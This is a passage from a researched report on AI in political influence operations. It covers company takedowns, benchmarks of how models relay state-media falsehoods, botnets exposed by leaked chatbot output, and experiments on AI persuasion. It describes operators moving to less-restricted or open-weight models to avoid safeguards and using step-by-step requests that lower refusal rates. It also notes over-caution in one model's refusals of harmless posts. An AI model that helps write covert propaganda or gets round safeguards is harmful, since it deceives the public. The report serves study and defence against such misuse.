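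Banned users also come back. The company behind "High Five" tried several times to return to ChatGPT. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation on Claude only after OpenAI shared a tip about banned users returning to OpenAI's platform.

Many requests give a model no clear reason to refuse. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text or building a website, which may be innocent or abusive depending on what the user does next. The company therefore looks for patterns in a user's behavior over time.

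### Testing models before operators do

Case reports show refusals that investigators happened to find. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 models from eight companies on the same requests. The researchers monitor about a million items a week from outlets and accounts with ties to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Software extracts claims from these items, and an LLM rates how much harm each claim would do if it were false and many people believed it. Each week the researchers add a sample of 50 high-harm claims to the test, leaving out any that an automated fact-check finds true.

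They put each claim to each model in four ways, from a plain request for a social media post to a request in which the model plays an influencer or campaigner. None of the prompts mentions propaganda or where the claim came from. Another LLM then judges the answer. It marks a claim as "preserved" if the post repeats it, "amplified" if the post makes it more harmful, and "attenuated" if the post removes most of the harm. The main score is:

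Integrity = 100% − (share of answers that preserve the claim + share that amplify it)

In July 2026 integrity ranged from 9.3 percent for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, to 91.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The results for seven of the models show how differently they behave (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Wrote a post | Preserved or amplified the claim | Amplified it | Did the same with harmless claims |
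|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.1 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.8 | 13.2 | 0.5 | 70 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.8 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 63.8 | 1.5 | 98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.7 | 66.6 | 4.2 | 96 |
| Ministral 14B | 99.9 | 90.7 | 62.2 | 96 |

GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote a post, but it still scored fairly well because it weakened the claim or left it out in more than half of its answers. Ministral 14B usually added harmful details of its own. Size did not explain the differences, since Mistral's three models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all scored about the same.

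The last column comes from a control test with 50 harmless facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO. Claude Haiku 4.5 relayed only 70 percent of these, partly because it added advice about journalism that the judge counted as weakening the claim. Part of its high integrity score therefore reflects general caution about political posts. A second control used 50 well-founded criticisms of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash relayed 18 percent of them, compared with 96 percent of the harmless facts, so political censorship probably explains some of its refusals.

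The plain request worked best overall. An operator would not have needed a cover story to get results from most of these models. Several of the more compliant models, such as Gemma 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, are open-weight.

The test has limits. It used only English prompts, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to be less careful in other languages. Some of the newer models had only about a week of data. The judge agreed with human raters on the main score 92.3 percent of the time. More importantly for astroturfing, the test covers harmful claims from state media, while praise for a Kenyan minister is closer to the harmless facts, which most models readily put into a post.

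*An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic tests its own models for election misuse. The company gave them 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, and counted a response as appropriate if the model refused a harmful request or helped with a legitimate one. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8 percent. In simulated conversations where the user worked toward an influence operation step by step, the scores fell to 94 percent for Opus and 90 percent for Sonnet.

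A score of 94 percent still leaves plenty of room for misuse because an operator can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 6 percent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about a 71 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough estimate, since real attempts are not independent and repeated tries may get the user banned.

Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run a campaign from start to finish. With their training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks. Refusals were therefore preventing the use of a good deal of existing ability, and users of open-weight models can often remove them. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the Mythos Preview evaluation, reports that Anthropic scored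 the model on 70 criteria in each scenario and found that it could not yet manage personas and networks of accounts effectively on its own. This fits the cases from the same year, in which people still did much of this work.

### What the companies cannot see

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it found and do not represent typical misuse. Readers therefore cannot use the published cases to estimate how common influence operations are, which countries run the most, or how many go undetected. The cases may also overrepresent careless operators. For example, Iranian users who hid their location from Anthropic still told Claude which institutions they worked for.

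The companies know little about what happens to a post after the chatbot writes it. They search for matching text online and rely on view counts that fake accounts may have inflated. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one official, but its operators could order artificial views, and Anthropic could not verify the numbers. Anthropic also banned some operators before they had time to build an audience, so their low reach is weak evidence that they would have failed anyway.

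New evidence can change a rating. In 2024 OpenAI placed a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category Three, mainly because British websites appeared to have partnered with it. The French agency VIGINUM and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fake and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category Two.

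The companies' records also cover little of what operators do with open-weight models. The Chinese unit's reports suggest that some well-funded operators prefer these models, so American companies' reports may reveal the least about the operations most able to avoid American chatbots. The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs" still chose ChatGPT to write about American AI policy, and OpenAI does not know why.

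The companies also have an interest in what they report. Each report advertises that its publisher catches abuse, and OpenAI had a more direct stake in the two Chinese campaigns. One criticized data centers, which OpenAI needs. OpenAI linked the other to X accounts that said ChatGPT had exposed their data, an allegation it calls entirely false. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI made the link because they reposted the campaign's material, and because accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours.

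That is reasonable evidence of coordination. OpenAI acknowledges that the campaigns do not appear to have changed public opinion. Its report also presents data centers as a foundation of American leadership and "democratic AI", a political claim that the account evidence neither supports nor weakens. Outsiders can check the public posts that OpenAI reproduced, but not the prompts that connect them to its users.

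## What outside investigators found on social media

AI companies can read an operator's prompts but often lose track of the posts. Outside researchers have only the posts and accounts to go on, so they have to work out from public traces whether one operator runs the accounts and, with separate evidence, whether an LLM wrote the text.

Some traces of automated accounts come from the model's output. When a chatbot refuses a request, the account may post the refusal as if it were an ordinary tweet. The account may also post an LLM's note about how it followed its instructions, which reveals part of the operator's brief. Other traces come from running many accounts at once. If hundreds of accounts make the same point in slightly different words, they may all be using one prompt. If they opened on the same day, or link to websites on the same server, they probably have one owner.

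Each trace can have an innocent explanation. People post chatbot refusals as jokes, and a candidate's real supporters repeat each other's phrases. The evidence is stronger when several traces appear on the same accounts.

### fox8: refusals posted by mistake

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a stock phrase in ChatGPT's refusals. The search covered October 2022 to April 2023 and returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. The researchers checked 100 accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output, so the phrase alone was a poor test for bots.

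The accounts that looked automated kept linking to the same three websites, one of which gave the "fox8" botnet its name. The sites posed as news outlets, took their articles from publications such as Forbes, and urged visitors to install suspicious software. All three were registered within two days in February 2023 and shared an IP address. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 linked to at least one of them.

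The behavior of the 1,140 fox8 accounts also pointed to one operator. Each followed about 13 others in the group on average, with much less variation than among ordinary users. In a pair of fox8 accounts, it was about 12 times as likely that one had replied to the other as in a pair from the rest of the search results. Many fox8 accounts posted selfies stolen from other sites.

Yang and Menczer found 1,205 tweets whose text revealed that a language model had written them. About 81 percent came from requests for harmful or negative content that broke OpenAI's rules, and 12 percent from requests for something the model could not do, such as browsing Twitter. Harmless requests seldom produce a refusal, so these figures don't show that most of the botnet's posts were abusive.

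Most of the botnet's content promoted cryptocurrency, so fox8 is more useful as an early example of the method than as evidence about political posts. The study would also be hard to repeat. Twitter ended free access to the data service researchers had relied on, and Yang and Menczer expected operators to stop posting such obvious mistakes.

### Digital Yard Signs: replies under other people's posts

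*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a political network of at least 686 X accounts that had written more than 130,000 posts by September 2024, all of them replies to other users. Linvill and Warren work at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, which studies online deception.

The accounts had European-sounding names and profile pictures of Donald Trump, Christian symbols or traditional families. They supported Trump for president and attacked four Democratic senators. In Republican primaries, they posted over 1,200 times for Frank LaRose in Ohio and over 2,800 times for Blake Masters in Arizona. Both candidates lost. Between political replies, the accounts chatted about baseball and hockey, probably to look normal.

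In May 2024, one account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown that it was an AI language model trained by OpenAI. In June the operator switched to Dolphin, a model that its developer had tuned to refuse fewer requests, but Dolphin kept adding notes about how well it had followed its instructions. One tweet about immigration included a note that it did not mention Israel, "as specified in the instructions". Another began with "Unbiased tweet" and then praised Trump's economic record. Some replies contained lines about saving kittens, which Linvill and Warren matched to standing instructions that Dolphin's developer had published on a blog.

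These leaks reveal more than fox8's refusals did. They identify the model and show roughly when the operator changed it. They also show that somebody had specified the political slant and banned certain topics.

Few people responded to the posts. By mid-September the whole network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one repost or like for every 23 posts. The average account had 24 followers, most of them apparently fake. But the replies appeared in threads that already had readers, and a typical reply got several dozen views. At 30 views each, 130,000 replies would have received roughly 4 million views, though one person could account for several of them. That is far more than the accounts could have got by posting to their own followers.

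Linvill and Warren compare the replies to yard signs, which people see as they pass by. The network mostly posted opinions and rarely stated outright falsehoods, so its apparent purpose was to make certain candidates look more popular. Schroeder and colleagues worry about this kind of false consensus, but these accounts fell well short of an AI swarm and did not reply when real users answered them.

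### PromptPasta: one message in many wordings

Older networks often used copypasta, blocks of text that people copy and paste. In *PromptPasta* (2025), Alethea, a company that sells tools for detecting online manipulation, describes the use of an LLM to reword each copy. It found at least 400 X accounts that together posted about 390 times a day, roughly once per account.

The accounts posted only replies, usually 5 to 15 minutes after the original post. Replies about Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, differed in wording but repeatedly called her "honest" and "transparent". Others praised Robert F. Kennedy Jr. or attacked Democrats in Congress by name. Many began by stating an identity, such as a proud Arizona Republican.

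The varied wording made it harder for Alethea's software to link the accounts by their text, so it relied mostly on other features. The operator had created most of the accounts in batches, on dates with no major news event to explain a rush of new users. Some shared a profile picture. They posted almost entirely on weekdays, mainly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time. Schoch and colleagues had found similar working hours in campaigns that predated LLMs, so automating the writing had not removed this clue.

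The evidence for which model was used is weaker, and Alethea calls it inconclusive. One account posted what looked like an error message, and Alethea got exactly the same words from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not every time it tried. When Alethea asked Gemini about the message, Gemini replied that the message sounded like a Google model. That reply adds little, because a chatbot has no record of what it wrote for other users, so its answer could only be based on style.

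The network's accounts also contradicted each other. In the spring of 2025, about 140 of them praised Trump officials for promising to release files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. After the Justice Department announced on July 7 that it would not release a client list, some of these accounts defended the decision while others accused Trump of lying. Alethea thinks the LLM's posts reflected the mood of online discussion instead of following a fixed script. The operator may instead have had several clients, but that would not easily explain why a single account both praised and attacked the television host Rachel Maddow. The LLM made posts cheap to produce, but the operator seems to have had weak control over the message, since someone who read every draft would probably have caught these reversals and the hashtag "#Trump2021".

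### CopyCop: articles that feed posts

The most detailed outside evidence about AI-written propaganda concerns articles. Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian influence operation that spreads invented or slanted stories, largely through CopyCop, a network of websites that look like news outlets. Some researchers use the two names interchangeably. Influencers and fake accounts share the stories on social media, and the websites make it look as if journalists had reported them.

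*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet with fictitious journalists. Until September 2023, it copied articles word for word from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On September 20, the wording became original, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere that day. One of the first new articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that it did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News.

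The switch let the researchers compare the site before and after it adopted AI. They had downloaded its articles before the BBC and Clemson exposed it in December, so the operators had no reason yet to clean it up. Across 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had published less in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

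They also tested whether the site covered a wider range of topics. A statistical model estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers measured the spread with entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the share of the article that belongs to the first topic, and so on. An article on a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article spreads over more topics. Wack and colleagues calculated H for each article and then averaged the results, so the rise in the average from 0.29 to 0.45 shows that individual articles mixed more topics. The average doesn't measure the range of subjects across a whole site, because a site could publish 28 articles on 28 unrelated subjects and still score close to zero.

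The site's choice of sources is better evidence of breadth. An LLM could translate Russian state media and add a partisan slant to mainstream reports, so the operators no longer needed articles that already had the right slant. Leaked notes described a cynical tone toward NATO and a preference for Republicans. Other notes contained importance scores for news stories, which suggests that the operators also used AI to choose what to copy. Coverage of guns and crime increased, even after the researchers controlled for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

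In a survey experiment, articles from the AI period were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The site therefore published more without an obvious loss of quality, at least by the standard of copied partisan news. However, this is one site, and its operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as staff or budget.

Most of these articles served to make the site look busy and genuine, as cover for more than a dozen carefully invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. Category Five of the Breakout Scale describes this kind of amplification.

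### A checklist left in an article

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) exam
ined a later stage of the same operation. It compared 2,646 French articles that 84 CopyCop sites published between December 2024 and December 2025, a collection named PROPAGIA, with 2,385 articles by human journalists from the French press group SIPA Ouest-France.

An LLM searched the CopyCop articles for traces of how they were produced and found at least one on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 cases the text included the writing model's comments on its task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Emmanuel Macron. In 81 cases the text was written in a persona, usually an expert with over 30 years of experience, and in 42 a French article contained leftover English text. The total of 238 cases equals about 9 percent of the number of articles. The researchers did not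 check the LLM's results against human judgments, so they treat the counts as approximate.

The most informative leak was a ten-point checklist at the end of one article, describing how the model had carried out each instruction. The instructions were to rewrite an existing article in French, keep the people and the substance, mention no other media, condemn Macron, Zelenskyy and the Ukrainian military leadership, and speak well of Vladimir Putin. One item asked for criticism of the French economy if the original mentioned it. According to the checklist, the original did not mention it, but the model had included some criticism anyway.

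A checklist in one article does not prove that the other 2,645 followed the same brief, so Icard and colleagues looked across the whole collection for the effects they would expect such a brief to have.

| Leaked instruction | What the researchers measured | CopyCop | Ouest-France group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite an existing article | Articles sharing more than half their sentences with another article | About 10% | 2.5% |
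| Mention no other media | Average share of sentences containing a quotation | 11% | 32% |
| Condemn Macron, Zelenskyy and Ukraine's military leaders | Objectivity score | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Condemn Macron, Zelenskyy and Ukraine's military leaders | Subjectivity score | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All four differences fit the checklist, but they would also fit propaganda by human writers, who have no particular reason to quote sources or sound objective. The table is therefore better evidence of a common brief than of who wrote the text, and the leaks are better evidence of AI.

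Icard and colleagues also tried to identify the model that wrote the CopyCop articles. Recorded Future, a company that investigates online threats, had attributed them to versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 that the operators ran on their own computers. The researchers tested this by having several LLMs rewrite the CopyCop articles and newspaper articles, on the assumption that an LLM changes AI-written text less than human writing. All three Llama models changed the CopyCop articles less, but so did Mistral and a model based on it, which nobody had suspected. Mistral showed the largest difference. Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more, and Qwen showed no significant difference. The results are consistent with Llama 3 but do not show that it was the model used, and some of the gap could come from differences between propaganda and ordinary news.

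### More text, but not much better

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine campaigns in *Cheap Tricks*, written for Graphika, a company that maps online networks. They concluded that AI had made the campaigns faster and larger, but that the quality remained low and few real people engaged with them. They found poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and generic website templates, not the more persuasive and harder to discover content that Goldstein and colleagues had predicted. One Chinese network, "Falsos Amigos", used AI to summarize articles from the state broadcaster CGTN and hide where they came from, but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures.

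The evidence on whether CopyCop reached many real people is mixed. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say its posts got minimal engagement, but they also cite a finding by the French agency VIGINUM that the operation had become highly visible. Recorded Future reported that CopyCop registered 120 new websites in three days in May 2024, and that by early June social media users had shared little or none of the sites' new AI-generated content. In 2025, however, the company found that pro-Russian influencers regularly brought the operation's targeted stories high engagement from real users, according to the cybersecurity site Red Hot Cyber.

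These findings are compatible if they describe different parts of the operation. The mass-produced AI articles help fill out the websites but get few readers, while a small number of invented stories travel widely because influencers share them. That also fits DC Weekly, where the stories that spread were carefully crafted. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts at least 200 more sites since March of that year, but describes only marginal improvements in the operation's methods.

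A 2026 New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated people who praised Trump. Three of the avatars, women at a racetrack, a stadium and a basketball court, told viewers that anyone who supported Trump had "just made a friend". All three videos had the same awkward caption. Other captions misspelled "president", and one avatar changed appearance six times over 37 videos.

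The quality was as low as Graphika would have predicted, but some posts had more than 500,000 views and several accounts had over 35,000 followers. Trump reposted content from one of them. Bots may have inflated the figures, although researchers who read the comments thought that many users believed the avatars were real. A low-quality campaign can therefore still find an audience. But these posts were videos, with text only in the captions and profiles, and TikTok can show a video to people who don't follow the account, so the view counts are weak evidence of how the same messages would have done as written posts.

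News coverage of the second case got far more attention than the campaign itself. On August 27, 2026, X announced it had identified about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. The primary source is a short post from the company's government affairs account. According to the post, as quoted in Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), 200 of the accounts (about 0.1 percent) were posting "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate" about AI and energy policy.

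X named no accounts, but it published screenshots, and Linvill searched Clemson's data from suspended X accounts for a hashtag visible in them. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search returned 90 posts, all from January, and that Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X appears to have suspended them after two or three posts each. X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views. Searching for one hashtag may have missed some of the 200 accounts, but X has published no figures suggesting that the others got more engagement.

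This was probably the same network that OpenAI had described in its June report on "Data Center Bandwagon". TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) notes that at least two of X's example images had already appeared in that report, and the campaign it described used the same hashtag. The operators had planned a much more ambitious campaign. According to OpenAI, a work report they had ChatGPT edit called for trustworthy personas with everyday lives, long-lasting accounts and paid advertising on Facebook.

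The campaign is a poor explanation for American opposition to data centers. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61 percent of Americans opposed building new ones in their area, up 12 percentage points since February and March. The posts Linvill found had already stopped by then.

Low engagement is not unique to AI text either. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterm elections, before ChatGPT existed. Of their 705,864 tweets, 84 percent got no likes.

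### Who is behind the accounts

Investigators can usually show that accounts work together more easily than they can show who controls them. Shared images, matching posting times and common instructions link accounts to each other but don't identify the person behind them. For example, Alethea concluded that the 400 accounts it studied were a coordinated network but did not attribute them to anyone.

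When investigators lack direct evidence of who runs a network, they reason from its targets and resources. Linvill and Warren thought Digital Yard Signs had too many accounts and too much technical skill behind it to be one enthusiast's hobby. They also doubted that a foreign government would care who won a Republican congressional primary in Arizona or whether North Carolina required voters to show ID. They concluded that a domestic campaign was possible and perhaps likely. The inference is sensible, but it depends on guesses about what governments want and does not identify a client.

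Platforms can see signals that outsiders cannot, including IP addresses, login patterns and device information, according to DiResta, who worked on such cases at the Stanford Internet Observatory. These can give a platform good reason to believe that a network operates from China, but they do not necessarily show who runs it or whether the Chinese government directs it. In the data center case, X described the accounts as "suspected Chinese". OpenAI's evidence was more specific and pointed to a private contractor with provincial governments as clients, which is quite different from an order from Beijing.

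Even well-studied operations can have disputed owners. The New York Times, citing researchers and US officials, linked DC Weekly's successor sites to remnants of the Internet Research Agency. Recorded Future (2024) found no evidence for this except that the sites amplified a foundation the agency's former owner had once financed. John Mark Dougan, the reported owner of DC Weekly, said the new sites were his and denied that they were part of a Russian operation. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy later tied CopyCop to a Moscow research center and to Russian military intelligence. The evidence of Russian involvement is stronger than the evidence linking the sites to the Internet Research Agency.

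Investigators disagree about what kind of activity the TikTok avatars were part of. TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts, reported "zero indication of covert influence operations", and called them spammers trying to attract engagement. Researchers told The New York Times that the accounts might belong to a content farm for hire, a foreign operation or an experiment. Someone who wants only advertising money may post the same content as a political operator, and viewers see the same apparent crowd of Trump supporters either way.

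Outsiders also have less material to check than they used to. DiResta says that platforms used to give researchers data on the networks they removed, and that the Stanford group published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. Some of these analyses supported the platform's account, but others did not. Linvill had to start from a hashtag in a screenshot to investigate X's 200,000 accounts.

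### Which networks come to light

Nearly all of these networks were found because their operators made mistakes, so outside investigators, like the AI companies, may have missed more careful operators. Yang and Menczer called fox8 probably "the tip of the iceberg" for this reason, although nobody can work out from the known networks how many remain undetected.

How investigators find networks also affects what the known cases look like. A search for refusals is more likely to find networks that ask commercial chatbots for abusive content. It is likely to miss an operator who asks an open-weight model for polite praise of a minister. If investigators catch mostly careless operators, reviews such as *Cheap Tricks* will find mostly careless work, whatever the overall quality. The known networks could have larger or smaller audiences than the undetected ones. A careful network might keep its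 accounts long enough to build an audience, but a network with a very large audience is more likely to attract an investigator.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy mention a possible example of a careful campaign. In leaked documents, the Chinese company GoLaxy claims that its systems use AI to profile people and write messages tailored to them. By November 2025, Graphika had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign. GoLaxy may have been exaggerating to win customers, or the campaigns may exist but leave few of the traces outsiders look for.

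Leaks may also be getting rarer on social media. The fox8 accounts had posted roughly 170,000 tweets, an average of about 150 each, and Yang and Menczer found 1,205 (about 7 in every 1,000) that revealed the use of a language model. Alethea describes one apparent error message from a network that posted about 35,000 times in 90 days. The comparison is loose because the two searches differed. Alethea connected the network mainly through account details and posting habits, and could easily have missed it by relying on a search for refusals.

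## Experiments on whether AI-written messages change opinions

To test whether AI-written messages change opinions, researchers randomly choose which participants read them. Eight large studies of AI-written political messages, published between 2024 and 2026, had about 150,000 participants in total. Most used arguments of a paragraph or two, or conversations lasting several minutes, so their results apply better to some uses of AI than to others.

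### How researchers measure persuasion

Participants usually rate how much they agree with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Software assigns each person at random either to a treatment group, which reads a persuasive message, or to a control group, which reads nothing or something neutral. Because chance makes the assignment, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else. Any difference between them that is too large to be luck must therefore come from the message:

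Treatment effect = average score of the treatment group − average score of the control group

If the treatment group averages 53 and the control group 50, the treatment effect is 3 points. Every reader may have moved 3 points, or one reader in ten may have moved 30 points while the rest did not move. The figure does not mean that 3 percent of readers changed sides. A reader who moves from 20 to 23 still opposes the policy, but a move from 49 to 52 turns narrow opposition into narrow support.

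Effects this small are hard to detect because people's opinions vary so much. If s is the standard deviation of the scores (their typical distance from the average) and each group has n people, the margin of error is about 1.96 × s × √(2/n). If s is 30 points and each group has 500 people, the margin is 3.7 points either way, so researchers could not tell a 3-point effect from no effect. With 2,000 people in each group, it falls to 1.9 points. Asking people's opinions both before and after the message also helps, because researchers can then account for where each person started.

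To measure decay, researchers contact both groups again and repeat the question. They include the control group because news in the meantime may have changed opinions in both groups. If a 3-point effect has shrunk to 1.2 points a month later, 40 percent of it remains.

### Single messages

The experiments most like reading a social media post show each participant one text. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) started with six real articles from covert campaigns linked to Iran or Russia. GPT-3 wrote three new articles on each topic, using a sentence or two from the original and examples of other propaganda. In December 2021, 8,221 Americans said whether they agreed with the main claim of each article. Every participant read articles on two of the topics and served as a control for the other four.

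Among participants who read no article, 24.4 percent agreed with the claim, compared with 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4 percent of those who read the original by human propagandists. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended claim. Without them, agreement among GPT-3's readers was 45.6 percent, not significantly different from the result for the originals. When the researchers improved the material given to GPT-3 and chose the best of three articles on each topic, agreement rose to 52.7 percent. However, they identified the best articles from participants' answers, which a propagandist would not have in advance.

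These increases of around 20 percentage points are changes in the share of people who agreed with a claim, so they are not comparable to a 20-point shift on an opinion scale. The claims were also unusual. One was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Many participants had probably never considered it, and they answered right after reading an article that asserted it.

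*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For the first two, the researchers also paid ordinary people to write messages and offered a $100 prize to the most persuasive writer. AI messages raised support for a smoking ban in public places by 3.6 points, and human messages raised it by 3.4. For an assault weapons ban, AI messages raised support by 1.8 points and human messages by 2.4. Neither difference between AI and human writers was statistically significant. The third experiment covered four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, and AI messages moved support by 3.2 points.

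Bai and colleagues also tested messages that a person had picked from five AI drafts. These did about 0.9 points better than unselected drafts, a gain that just missed statistical significance. Human review may therefore be more useful for catching failed drafts than for finding exceptional ones, which would favor an operator who skips most of the review to save money.

The AI messages worked better on Democrats and on people who already leaned toward the policy. Because Democrats are more likely to favor gun control, the experiments cannot show whether Democrats are easier to persuade in general. Part of the average effect came from strengthening existing support, which may matter less to a campaign that needs to win new supporters.

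### Larger models and tailored messages

If larger models wrote much more persuasive posts, operators with access to the best ones would have a growing advantage. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested whether larger models are more persuasive, using 24 models and 25,982 American adults in spring 2024. The models wrote 720 messages of about 200 words on ten issues. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, whose sizes are secret, but the researchers assumed each had at least 300 billion.

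Messages from a model of average size moved readers' opinions by 5.8 points. Each doubling in model size added about 0.9 points, so going from 7 to 14 billion parameters added about as much as going from 150 to 300 billion. Some small models were more persuasive than this pattern predicts. Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model that can run on a good home computer, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by people.

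The larger models seem to have been more persuasive mostly because they were better at basic requirements: writing a legible message, staying on topic and arguing for the side they were assigned. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for these, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The biggest models already met all three requirements every time. The curve that best fitted the results implied that models 10 to 100 times larger would gain only about a point. Another curve, which fitted somewhat less well, implied a gain of up to 5 points, so the forecast is less certain than the finding about existing models.

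Operators who use open-weight models to avoid OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards give up little persuasiveness in a short message. But a weaker model may still make more of the kinds of mistakes that exposed earlier networks.

Another worry was that an LLM would use each reader's personal details to persuade them. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, collected details such as age, religion, occupation and party from 8,587 Americans, then had GPT-4 write messages in real time. Some participants got a message tailored to their own details, some got one tailored to false details, and others got a generic message. The false version let the researchers check whether a tailored message worked because it fitted the reader or because of the style GPT-4 used when tailoring.

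The generic messages moved opinion by 6.2 points, correctly tailored ones by 4.8 and wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. The difference between the generic and correctly tailored messages could easily be due to chance, but the generic messages were clearly more persuasive than the wrongly tailored ones. Using nine facts about a reader worked no better than using one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may not accurately represent what particular groups believe, or may reduce them to stereotypes. Alternatively, the best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone.

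Later experiments mostly agree that tailoring adds little. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 3,681 Americans on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom. Tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones, although the studies were large enough to detect a 2-point difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments in which tailoring helped, but only by 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point with any method. Argyle and colleagues cite other research that found larger gains, so the question is not fully settled.

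In these tests the model had only about as much information as a questionnaire would collect, far less than the private messages and profiles held by the operation that impersonated an Iranian activist. Nobody has shown in an experiment how much such material would improve a message, and it could also help an operator choose whom to approach.

### Conversations

Replies and private messages let an operator answer objections. Hackenburg and colleagues studied this with 76,977 British adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Each participant chatted with a model that argued for a set position. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

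Some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to the AI. Conversation was 2.9 points (41 percent) more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52 percent) more persuasive with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages moved readers by about 7 points and the conversations moved participants by about 10. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

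Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage for conversation. Their studies could have detected a 3-point gain, so sample size is unlikely to explain the different results. What the models said may explain them better. In the American studies, the conversations made much the same core arguments as the single messages, and in one version the model mainly asked questions. The British experiments suggest that a conversation persuades largely because it delivers more facts, or at least more statements that sound like facts.

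Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the reader's moral values were less persuasive than facts. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a second model that predicted which of a dozen or more possible replies would be most convincing. Using it to choose replies raised an open-weight Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. A small operator could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without access to a commercial one, though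 the researchers needed more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train the second model.

The more persuasive models were often less accurate. About 81 percent of all claims in the conversations were accurate, but telling the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent. Under the most persuasive combination of conditions, models made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent were inaccurate.

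False claims did not seem to make messages more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up its information, its claims became less accurate but no more convincing. Models asked for many facts probably ran out of good ones and started adding false ones. An operator who doesn't care about accuracy has no reason to prevent this, so readers get more falsehoods even if nobody set out to lie.

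### AI against expert persuaders

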